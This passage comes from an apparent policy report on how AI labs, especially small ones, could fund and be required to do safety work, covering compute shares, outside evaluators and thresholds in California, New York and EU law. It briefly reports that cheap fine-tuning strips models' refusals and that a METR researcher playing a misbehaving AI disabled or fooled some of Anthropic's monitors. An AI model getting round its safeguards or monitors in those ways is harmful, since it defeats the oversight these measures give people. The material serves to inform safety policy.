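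The AI Futures Project itself thinks that a constant share has a serious weakness. Most of the extra time it provides comes while models are still fairly weak, but time is more valuable later, when models are more dangerous and can also help with safety research. Ideally, the group would have outside assessors estimate each lab's risk and have the government cap it, for example at about 1 percent a month. But that depends on the assessors' judgement, and companies would press them for favourable estimates. A compute share is easier to check and harder for a government to use against a company it dislikes.

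### What a country might spend

An economist might set the amount by asking what people would pay to avoid the danger. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) begins with Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4 percent of its GDP to limit a disease that threatened to kill about 0.3 percent of people. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI is at least that large.

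If s is the share of GDP that a country should spend, Jones's condition is

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here δ is the risk of extinction and v is the value of a person's remaining life, divided by what that person consumes in a year. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, which makes v about 180. If the risk is 1 percent and η is 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so the country should spend about 1.8 percent of GDP.

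In the main case of Jones's fuller model, the risk is 1 percent over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best amount to spend is then 15.8 percent of GDP every year, even if people care nothing for future generations. When Jones varied the inputs in 10 million simulations, the best amount averaged 8.1 percent. It was zero in about a third of them, because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it.

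Nobody has measured how effective the spending would be, but the shortage of people suggests that it would not be very effective at first. One percent of American GDP is about $290 billion a year, or over $260 million for each of the roughly 1,100 people who worked in AI safety in September 2025.

Jones's percentage also applies to a country, and labs have little reason to spend on that scale because most of the harm would fall on other people. Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips and use the money for safety research. Such a tax would take little from a small lab, which buys few chips, and could pay for research that the lab can't afford. The tax would also offset part of the fall in chip prices.

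### Who gives up the compute

A lab that gives more compute to safety has to take it from something else. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* compares taking it from customers with taking it from capability research. It models one leading lab in the same kind of takeoff period as in Gan's model of competing labs. At full speed, the lab gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. The takeoff lasts 18 months, and the lab's total compute doubles every six months.

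Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S. Each month it grows by

0.086 × [½ + ½√(s/5%)]

where s is now safety's share of compute. Half of the learning at the 5 percent share needs no compute of its own, since a lab can learn from studying the models it has already released. The other half has diminishing returns, so a lab must quadruple the share to double it.

Safety knowledge, S, multiplies all later danger by e^(−S). At a 5 percent share, it halves the danger about every eight months, and at 15 percent about every six. Before this reduction, some danger builds up each month that a model is in use, and some comes with each gain in capability, however slowly the lab makes it. The total hazard, H, is the reduced danger added up over the whole takeoff. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), which is 75 percent at full speed.

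A regulator then raises safety's share, provided that customers lose no more than 11.5 percent of the value they would have got from the lab's services during the takeoff. The table shows the results if all the extra compute is taken from customers.

| Rule | Safety's share of compute | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 75% |
| Constant share | 14.8% | 58% |
| Two stages | 25.8%, then 5% | 52% |
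| Twelve stages | Over a third at first, falling to 5% | 51% |

Safety research does more good early in the takeoff because its results reduce the danger for the rest of it. Customers also give up less early on, because the lab has weaker models and less compute then. A constant share therefore achieves only about 17 of the 24 percentage points that better timing would. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead, the twelve-stage rule lowers it to 14 percent.

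Taking compute for safety from capability research would delay each new capability, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up. For a small change from the constant rule in the table, this cuts the hazard by 25 percent more than taking the same compute from customers. But customers would wait longer for better models, and for the compute that capability research no longer needs after the takeoff. If customers could use all of that compute straight away, they would lose a lot from the delay, so it is better to take the safety compute from their current share. If they could use no more than their original 45 percent, capability research should give up some compute too. The better choice changes when the share customers could use reaches 63.5 percent.

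The answer also depends on how much compute already goes to capability research. If that share is above 64 percent, slowing research is the better choice however much compute customers can use, because each percentage point taken from a larger share causes less delay. Anthropic's accounts imply that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes that Anthropic should take extra safety compute from capability research. However, the 73 percent includes free users and Anthropic's own use of its models, so the research share could be below 64 percent.

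Most of the inputs are assumptions. The 18 months and the 75 percent again come from the AI Futures Project, which also judged that careful regulation could reduce the risk to 40 percent. Gan interpreted that judgement as the effect of a 12-month pause and chose the 0.086 to match it. Gan also assumed the 50, 5 and 45 percent split, the diminishing returns and the division of the danger into two sources. The fall from 75 to 51 percent therefore shows what these judgements imply and is not a forecast.

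The model's results depend most on how productive safety research is. If safety research were a quarter as productive and nothing else in the model changed, the chance of catastrophe at full speed would be 97.9 percent, and a constant safety share of 14.5 percent would lower it only to 96.8 percent. The model also leaves out misuse.

### The same percentage at a small lab and a large one

Gan assumes that learning depends on the share of compute used for safety, not the amount. This may be a fair simplification for one large lab over 18 months, but applied to labs of different sizes, it would mean that a 30-person company learns as much from 5 percent of its chips as OpenAI does from 5 percent of its own.

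A fixed share of money has a similar problem. The table shows what two percentages would come to at the three labs whose safety programmes were costed earlier. All three labs have models near the frontier.

| $ million a year | 30 people | 300 people | 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole budget | 25 | 300 | 10,000 |
| Cost of a full safety programme | 14.0 | 22.8 | 206 |
| 3 percent of the budget | 0.75 | 9 | 300 |
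| One-third of the budget | 8.3 | 100 | 3,333 |

At 3 percent, the largest lab can pay for its whole programme and have over $90 million left. The smallest can hire two people at $350,000 each, with $50,000 left for test runs. Two people could run public tests on a weak model, but they couldn't keep criminals away from the weights of a strong one. Even a third of the budget would not cover the small lab's programme, while at the largest lab it would pay for the programme 16 times over. (Bengio and his co-authors addressed their proposal to large companies and applied it only to research budgets.)

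Reserving a share of compute for safety suits a small lab even less. Suppose the 30-person lab spends $10 million of its budget on compute. A quarter of that is $2.5 million of chip time, about three times what its tests and filters need, but none of it can go to salaries, which make up most of the programme's cost.

A share rule therefore can't replace a minimum level of safety work, which would depend on how dangerous the lab's model is. A government could combine the two by requiring whichever is larger:

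required spending = max(M, pB)

where M is the cost of the minimum programme for that lab's model, p is the share and B is the budget. If M is the full programme in the table and p is 3 percent, the minimum decides the amount for the two smaller labs and the share decides it for the largest. A 30-person lab with a weak model would have an M of only about $1.1 million. It would be better to define the minimum as a list of tests and protections than as a sum of money, so that labs can save when the work gets cheaper.

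### Checking how labs use their compute

The White House accord of September 2026 commits six AI and chip companies to monitor their models and let auditors assess their controls. But, as Gan points out, it doesn't reserve any compute for safety research, so nobody has yet had to check whether companies set aside a required share.

Some of the checking would be fairly easy, because cloud companies can see whether a customer is training a model or serving users. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how outsiders estimate the compute that five large developers use for each purpose. Separating safety research from capability research is much harder, and labs don't yet keep the necessary records. Anthropic told investors that it assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

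Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and monitor figures like these, with about as much access as its own risk assessment staff. The AI Futures Project thinks that harsh penalties, interviews and whistleblower protection might together be enough to verify how labs use their compute, but that auditors with extensive access would still be best.

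Even then, the public may have to trust the auditors' conclusions without seeing the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to the company. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. A detailed breakdown of a lab's compute could similarly reveal its plans.

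A lab could also meet the target by relabelling existing work as safety research. If it gives 6 percent of its research compute to safety and the law requires 25, it could close the gap this way instead of starting new safety projects. It may not need to lie, because a lot of research improves both safety and performance. Training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do something unintended, and also makes it a better product. A test of how well a model does AI research measures a danger and helps engineers see what to improve. Methods for training a strong model on a weaker one's judgements, like those in Wen and colleagues' experiment, might help people control future models or simply make them perform better.

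The AI Futures Project would discourage labs from using their safety compute for capability research by making them publish the results, and most of the code, from that compute. A lab that used it for capability research anyway would pay the full cost and share the benefit with every rival. Auditors would mainly have to check that the lab had published everything except secrets such as a model's design. Small labs could also use whatever the large ones published.

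However, a lab might keep its best methods out of its safety experiments to avoid leaking them, in which case the results might not apply to its strongest models. Publishing some safety work is also a bad idea, such as hacking tests that models could then train on, or detailed tests for weapons skills that could help an attacker.

The size of the share should also depend on how much safety work advances capabilities. The AI Futures Project assumes that safety compute advances them a fifth as much as the same amount of capability research would, and Gan tests the same figure. In Gan's model, this effect means a safety rule delays better models less, so a regulator could demand more safety research without increasing the loss to customers. A regulator who fixed a constant share without knowing about the effect could leave the chance of catastrophe up to 5.9 percentage points higher than necessary.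 Where safety work doesn't advance capabilities, not knowing how productive it is raises that chance by at most 0.15 points. Auditors should therefore try to measure how much safety research speeds up capability research, as well as how much compute it uses.

Checks like these are expensive for a small lab. One full-time auditor at $350,000 would cost almost half of what a 3 percent share would reserve for safety at the 30-person lab. The auditor would also struggle to separate safety work from other work, because the same engineers train and test the model.

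## Safety work a small lab can buy, share or inherit

By the estimate above, a lab near the frontier needs about 36 people for a full safety programme, which is more than a 30-person lab employs. But a small lab doesn't have to do all of the work itself. Outsiders can test its models, and it can download tests and filters, start from a model that another lab has already made safer, and share research with its rivals.

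### Outside evaluators

Several small organisations test other companies' models, and most specialise in one field. As Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues explain in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Apollo Research looks mainly for deception and SecureBio assesses biological risks, while FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Haize Labs test how well safeguards resist attack. A lab gets expertise that it couldn't employ full-time, for perhaps $200,000 per model at the rates used earlier. It still has to fix the problems the testers find and, for a thorough test, prepare a version of the model with fewer safeguards, provide a reliable connection and explain how it trained the model.

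Some evaluators can't be hired, such as METR, which is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. Twelve came from partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic or both. The other three covered Chinese open-weight models, which METR tested without the developers' involvement. A small lab that publishes its weights might get a free test this way, but only after anyone can download the model.

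Safety evaluators are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating frontier AI for safety. They choose projects partly by how risky the system is and how much they would learn from it. A model that only matches what a leading lab released two years ago would rank low on both.

Suppose there are 300 testers who spend a fifth of their time on assessments and the rest on research and building tests. If an assessment takes five people six weeks, the testers could complete about 90 a year. If each model needs separate assessments for biology, hacking and deception, that is enough for about 30 models a year. This would cover the 14 to 16 models a year that Kumar and Manning expect near the frontier, but not the roughly 44 a year that their forecast implies above the European Union's compute threshold.

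Evaluators may also turn down the most dangerous models. Brundage and colleagues point out that a lawsuit could cost an evaluator far more than its fee, for example if a lab sues over a bad result that hurts its share price. Labs and evaluators also have no standard terms, so they negotiate a confidential contract for almost every test, which is easier for a large lab with its own lawyers.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body, funded by industry fees, that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits. If the fees rose with revenue, small labs could pay less than their audits cost. But the fees would be optional, so a lab that didn't want an audit could stay out.

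### Government institutes

Government institutes test models too, and some have security expertise that private evaluators lack. The UK AI Security Institute is the best equipped, with over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues. Its American counterpart, CAISI, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) calls it "tiny" and reports that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Small labs therefore can't learn from its work on other companies' models.

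Politics can also limit this testing. CAISSI's staff now report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give Britain's institute new models before release. It reversed that decision in October, according to a Telegraph report described in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The American framework for testing models' hacking abilities is voluntary, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026).

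In other countries, a lab's own government institute may be unable to run a test alone. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined three joint exercises by an international network of ten institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute moved from labelling data to designing tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but no published record shows it running a model. A Kenyan lab could probably get local help deciding what to test for in Kiswahili, but might depend on Britain or Singapore to run the test.

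Even a lab that gets a government test receives only results, and has to build the safeguards itself.

### Free tests and filters

A lab can use free safety software without waiting its turn. METR has released Hawk, its platform for running large numbers of tests in the cloud, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute gives away a similar tool called Inspect. Labs can also download filters, such as Meta's Llama Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard.

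In the earlier budget, eight people built and ran tests and filters for $2.8 million out of $14 million. Free tools could save much of that, but someone still has to run the tests, read the transcripts and fit the filter to the lab's own product. The lab also has to pay people to test the filter by attacking it.

Public tools are less reliable than private ones because attackers can download a filter and practise getting past it, and models may have trained on a test's answers. But training on the answers raises a model's score, so a low score on a public test is still reassuring if the testers tried hard to bring out the model's abilities. Free public tests are therefore most useful to a lab that needs to confirm that its model is weak.

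### Starting from another lab's model

A lab that builds on another lab's model may inherit some of that lab's safety work, and may then do less of its own. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this with one provider that sells several competing firms access to a language model. The provider first decides how much safety data to collect and train on. The firms then negotiate their fees, add safety data of their own and compete for customers. The firms need not be labs, but the same reasoning applies to a small lab that trains someone else's model further.

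If the provider uses n training examples, they are worth n^ρ examples to each firm, where ρ is between 0 and 1 because general data fits a firm's product less well than its own data does. Each firm then adds

k = max(0, k_m − n^ρ)

where k_m is the firm's target, the point at which one more example would cost as much as it saves in accidents. As the provider does more, each firm does less, but the total never falls. It stays at k_m until the provider's data alone exceeds the target, and only then does it rise.

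In the example below, the target is 100 examples, ρ is ½, and there are ten firms. The provider can collect an example for a tenth of what it costs a firm. The last column shows everyone's total spending, where 1 is what a firm pays for one example.

| Provider's examples | Worth to each firm | Each firm adds | Total per firm | Cost to the industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the starting level) | 1 | 99 | 100 | 990 |
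| 625 | 25 | 75 | 100 | 812 |
| 2,500 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 750 |
| 40,000 | 200 | 0 | 200 | 4,000 |

Of these options, 2,500 examples is the cheapest for the industry. But the provider earns money from safety only through its fees. If it can negotiate a flat fee equal to half of what its data saves the firms, it provides only 625 examples. The firms would gain by jointly paying it to provide more, but each negotiates alone. In this example, the provider's low investment costs the firms money but doesn't make their products less safe, because the firms make up the difference themselves.

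Competition among the firms has the opposite effect. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, and it ignores their losses when it decides how much to invest in safety. In Tsoy's model, if the firms' products are moderately similar (a substitutability of ½) and doubling the safety data halves the accidents, ten competing firms each aim for twice the safety that would maximise their joint profit. Adding firms can still lower each firm's target, because each sells less in a crowded market. The target is a third lower with ten firms than with two.

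Tsoy's model covers errors such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, where the firm pays for its own accidents and more data makes them predictably rarer. It excludes catastrophic risks. When most of the harm falls on outsiders, as with weapons misuse, a lab has much less reason to do the safety work the provider left undone.

Tsoy also assumes that the provider's safety work still counts after a firm trains the model further. With open-weight models, much of it can be lost. Filters and monitoring run outside the model, so a lab that downloads the weights doesn't get them automatically. The lab does get a model trained to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can easily undo those refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues trained a version of Meta's Llama 2 on an ordinary, benign set of instructions.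 The share of harmful requests that got a fully harmful answer rose from 0.3 to 16 percent. Removing the refusals deliberately is even easier, and for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo it took only ten harmful examples and cost less than $0.20.

A model is harder to retrain for harmful use if it never learned the dangerous knowledge. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after the main training. They could still use dangerous information included in a prompt. A small lab that starts from finished weights can't filter the original training data, but it can choose a model whose developer filtered it.

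A small lab can also use the risk assessment published by the maker of the model it builds on. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models, it studied how dangerous further training could make them, and outside experts criticised drafts of the study. A lab that builds on gpt-oss can start from those findings but should repeat the main tests after its own training.

### Joint work between labs

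The main industry body for safety, the Frontier Model Forum, mostly serves large companies. Its members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). The forum has a fund for independent safety research, and its members have agreed to share information with each other. Small labs outside the forum can use what it publishes but not what its members share privately.

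Labs can also work together directly. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own tests on the other's public models. Two small labs could do the same for little more than the cost of staff time, and each might notice problems the other had missed. But if neither employs a weapons expert, both could miss the same danger. Felstead suggests that labs could also share compute for safety work, which would help smaller labs in particular, though shared compute would only cover test runs and each lab would still need staff.

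Competition law makes some labs nervous about cooperating. American courts condemn some agreements between competitors almost automatically, including those to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output. They judge most others by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. Felstead thinks joint red-teaming, sharing incident reports and building test models together would probably pass this test. But a lab may still avoid them, because both the government and private companies can sue, and even a case the lab wins can be expensive.

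An agreement to pause development is riskier, since a court could see it as restricting output. A lab can lawfully pause on its own, and all labs can pause if a law requires it. If labs promise a shared auditor that they will all stop when any one of them fails a test, Felstead thinks they would have an arguable defence but not a certain one.

In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew guidelines that had generally treated a collaboration as safe from antitrust challenge if the partners together held no more than 20 percent of the market. A group of small labs would probably have qualified, though the largest labs would not have. Felstead proposes new guidelines that explicitly protect safety research, or a legal exemption like the one that has let companies share information about cyberattacks since 2015. In the meantime, labs can ask the Justice Department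 how it would view a planned project.

Even if the law were clear, labs would still have commercial reasons for secrecy. Testing is most useful before release, but a lab that shows a rival an unreleased model may reveal its plans. If the labs also exchange release dates or prices, they raise the legal risk.

Free-riding is a further obstacle. Suppose a new set of tests costs $5 million to build and would be worth $300,000 to each of 50 labs. The tests would be worth three times their cost, and an equal share would be only $100,000. But no lab would pay for them alone, and each would prefer to download them after the others had paid. The labs that paid could keep the tests to themselves, but that would exclude the labs with the least money. A compulsory charge on the whole industry would avoid the problem, and Brundage and colleagues think that even a small one could greatly expand outside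 auditing in some cases.

### What the lab has to do itself

If outsiders and free tools replaced everyone who builds tests and filters, the lab would still need 28 of the 36 people in the earlier budget, including 24 in security. A lab can hire companies to test its office network by trying to break in, or to certify its ordinary security practices. The market for these services is well developed, but Brundage and colleagues find that outside checks on the protection of model weights are much less mature. A cloud company can guard the building and the machines, but the lab still decides which employees can copy the weights, and one of those employees could steal a copy on a USB stick.

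The lab also has to decide whether to release a model. Evaluators can report what they found, but they usually have access to the model for a few weeks at most, and an update can make their findings outdated within days. Someone at the lab therefore has to know when a change is large enough to need new tests and be able to delay a launch until the results arrive.

Outsiders can help a lab prepare for incidents by looking for gaps in its monitoring. In early 2026 a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled some of the company's monitors with modest effort. The lab's own engineers have to repair such monitors. A hired firm can watch for alarms at night, but it must be able to reach someone with the authority to take the model offline.

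## Which labs the safety laws cover

Most laws on advanced AI exempt small labs on purpose. Each law's duties apply only above a legal threshold of training compute, revenue or spending, and lawmakers have mostly chosen thresholds that only large developers reach. California's main statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" as one of its aims. It also states that such companies' models may one day pose a catastrophic risk, and that California may then need another law.

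### SB 1047 and the dispute over small developers

California's first attempt, SB 1047, failed in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener's original version covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model likely to perform as well as one of those. Start-ups, investors and open-source developers objected that the second criterion could cover start-ups' and open-source models as training got cheaper. Wiener then limited the bill to models that also cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would cover a company that further trained someone else's model only if the company spent more than $10 million doing so.

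Opponents still argued that the bill would hurt small labs indirectly. If large developers were held responsible for what others did with their models, they might stop publishing the weights, and small labs would lose the models they build on. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous.

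Wiener's next bill, SB 53, mostly requires labs to disclose what they do. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, lawmakers responded to the bill's critics by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, excluding models below the compute threshold, dropping the independent audits planned from 2030, and removing the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

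### California and New York

SB 53 has two thresholds. A lab is a "frontier developer" if it trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. (The statute calls every model above the compute threshold a "frontier model", however far behind the leaders it may be.)

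| Duty under SB 53 | Revenue up to $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Protect safety staff who report dangers | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments | No | Yes |
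| Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Civil penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

A frontier developer with less revenue therefore has duties but faces no civil penalty for ignoring most of them, although an employee can sue over retaliation. Large developers also have a lot of freedom. Their frameworks must describe how they test models, use outside evaluators and protect weights, but SB 53 sets no minimum standard for any of this and doesn't require a safety team. The penalties are also low compared with the cost of the work. In the earlier budget for a 300-person lab, security staff cost $8.4 million a year.

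New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to change it, and signed the changes on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, has the same two thresholds as California's law and most of the same duties. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days. Large developers must also file a statement naming their main owners and contacts, and share the running costs of a new state office that will enforce the law.

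The amendments weakened the law in several ways. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that they cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains that the original law applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for training. A lab that spends $1 billion of its investors' money on training and sells nothing would have been a large developer under the original law, but is not one under the amended law. An earlier New York State Senate text also covered models distilled from a frontier model, but the amended law has no such clause.

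### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act has a much lower compute threshold and no revenue test. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine labs for breaking them since August 2026. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, images or video. The lab must then document the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Labs that publish their weights under a free licence are exempt from the first two duties.

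The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The lab must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. These duties apply whether or not the lab publishes the weights. A lab can argue that its model poses no such risk despite the compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on its test results, number of users and other criteria. These rules apply to any lab that offers its model in the EU, wherever the lab is based. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that the EU's disclosures go to regulators, while California's go on the lab's website.

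A lab that trains someone else's model further usually takes on these duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The further training for Llama-SEA-LION, for example, took 76,000 chip-hours, around 1 percent of the roughly 7 million that Meta reported for a Llama model of the same size.

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but a lab that doesn't sign still has to comply with the Act in some other way. The code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

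Small firms get modest relief. The Act calls for simpler ways for them to comply, and the code lets small and medium-sized signatories ask the EU's AI Office for help, such as with arranging outside evaluations. But a small lab that trains a model with more than 10^25 operations has the same basic duties as Google. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and €15 million would be more than half the yearly budget of the 30-person lab costed earlier. Regulators must keep fines proportionate, so such a lab would probably pay much less.

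### Federal drafts and the White House accord

Federal law could still override the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that hinder a light national standard. The order doesn't cancel any state law, but SB 53, by its own terms, doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it.

Congress has considered doing so. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state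 laws*). A Senate draft from September would go further by creating a duty of care for AI companies and letting the government block unsafe models, but it would also override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

Neither draft is law. The House version would probably leave smaller frontier developers with fewer duties than they have now, because it would suspend California's rules for them and impose new rules only on large developers.

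The White House has relied on promises instead. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
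2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees everyone involved.

The second layer comes closer to requiring a safety team than anything in SB 53 or the RAISE Act. But the accord creates no legal duties and, as Gan points out, sets no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. The accord mentions that laws might follow, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

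Most labs are outside the accord. All six signatories are American (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*), and one of them, Nvidia, is mainly a chip company. Five of the nine labs in the Future of Life Institute's index signed. The other four, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, are the ones that got an F for risk assessment. A 30-person start-up could sign, but it would struggle to staff one team to run the controls and another to check them.

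### Five labs under these rules

The table applies the rules to five labs. OpenAI doesn't publish its training compute, but its *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how it complies with Californian and European law, which implies that it is above both thresholds. Its annual revenue rate passed $40 billion in 2026. Epoch AI estimated the compute for Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek's R1, and the Financial Times reported Mistral's revenue rate in February 2026. The compute figure for Arcee's Trinity uses a standard approximation of six operations per active parameter per token (a word or piece of a word). Arcee gives 13 billion active parameters and 17 trillion tokens, so the result is 6 × 13 billion × 17 trillion, or about 1.3 × 10^24 operations.

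| Lab | Training compute | Yearly revenue | California and New York | EU | Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (US) | Above 10^26 | Over $40 billion | Full duties | Systemic-risk duties | Signed |
| Safe Superintelligence (US and Israel) | Not published | No product on sale in 2025 | Light duties if above 10^26 | None until it offers a model there | Not signed |
| Mistral (France) | 2 × 10^25 | Over $400 million | None | Systemic-risk duties | Not signed |
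| DeepSeek (China) | 4 × 10^24 | Not published | None | Copyright policy and data summary | Not signed |
| Arcee (US) | 1.3 × 10^24 | Not published | None | Copyright policy and data summary | Not signed |

Only OpenAI has full duties under all the laws. The European rules cover Mistral because their compute threshold is a tenth of California's. The safety duties don't apply to DeepSeek on either continent, despite R1's strong results. These findings are for the models named here, and a lab's newer models may have used more compute. Models already on the EU market before August 2025, including R1 and Mistral Large 2, have until August 2027 to comply.

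### What each test misses

Training compute is a rough guide to what a model can do, and a lab knows it before training starts. But a compute threshold misses efficient models like R1, specialised models that need little compute, and the ability a model gains by reasoning for longer after training. A lab can stay below the threshold by stopping a run at 9.9 × 10^25 operations, training on a stronger model's outputs, or starting from someone else's weights. SB 53 counts fine-tuning, but it defines a frontier developer by the compute that the developer itself used, so a lab that adds a little training to another lab's huge model is probably exempt.

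Revenue shows whether a lab can pay for safety work, and accountants can check it, but it has little to do with how dangerous the lab's models are. A lab that lives on investors' money or gives its models away may have a very capable model and almost no sales. Because SB 53 uses revenue from the previous calendar year, a lab whose revenue jumps from $100 million in 2027 to $5 billion in 2028 would keep its lighter duties until January 2029. The rule on affiliates stops a large company from staying under the revenue threshold by putting its lab in a small subsidiary, but it wouldn't stop a lab from selling through an independent company that keeps most of the revenue.

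A test based on research spending would include well-funded labs with nothing to sell, such as Safe Superintelligence. It would miss labs that copy others cheaply, and private companies rarely publish what they spend. A lab could also stay below the threshold by taking free chips from an investor or by recording research as product development.

A regulator with the power to designate models can bring any model under the law, whatever it cost. But the regulator has to notice the model, gather evidence and perhaps defend its decision in court. This may take too long for an open-weight model, because people will have downloaded it by then. A company can also lobby against its own designation more easily than it can change a threshold set in a statute.

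### How cheaper training weakens a fixed threshold

As chips get cheaper, smaller labs can afford enough operations to cross a compute threshold. But better software lets a lab reach the same capability with fewer operations, which puts dangerous models below the threshold.

Suppose a capability takes 10^27 operations today. The table shows how long the compute it needs stays above each threshold at the rates of software progress used earlier. The last column shows how much compute today's methods would need to match a model built three years from now with compute just below California's threshold.

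| Software progress | Falls below 10^26 after | Falls below 10^25 after | A 10^26 model in three years equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 2.7 × 10^27 today |
| 6× a year | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 2.2 × 10^28 today |
| 10× a year | 1.0 year | 2.0 years | 10^29 today |

The training cost of DeepSeek's V3 allows a rough estimate of what it would cost to reach the thresholds. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations and cost $5.6 million. At the same cost per operation, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $170 million, and one of 10^25 about $17 million. If chips improve by 49 percent a year, these costs would fall to about $51 million and $5.1 million after three years. A 30-person lab could then afford to cross the European threshold of 10^25 operations, but it could just as well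 use better software to train a similar model without crossing it.

A threshold in dollars weakens faster, because both kinds of progress make a capability cheaper to build. At the sixfold rate, a capability that costs $1 billion today would cost less than $100 million in about a year. The $100 million tests in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have had this problem.

### Updating the number, measuring capability or regulating the company

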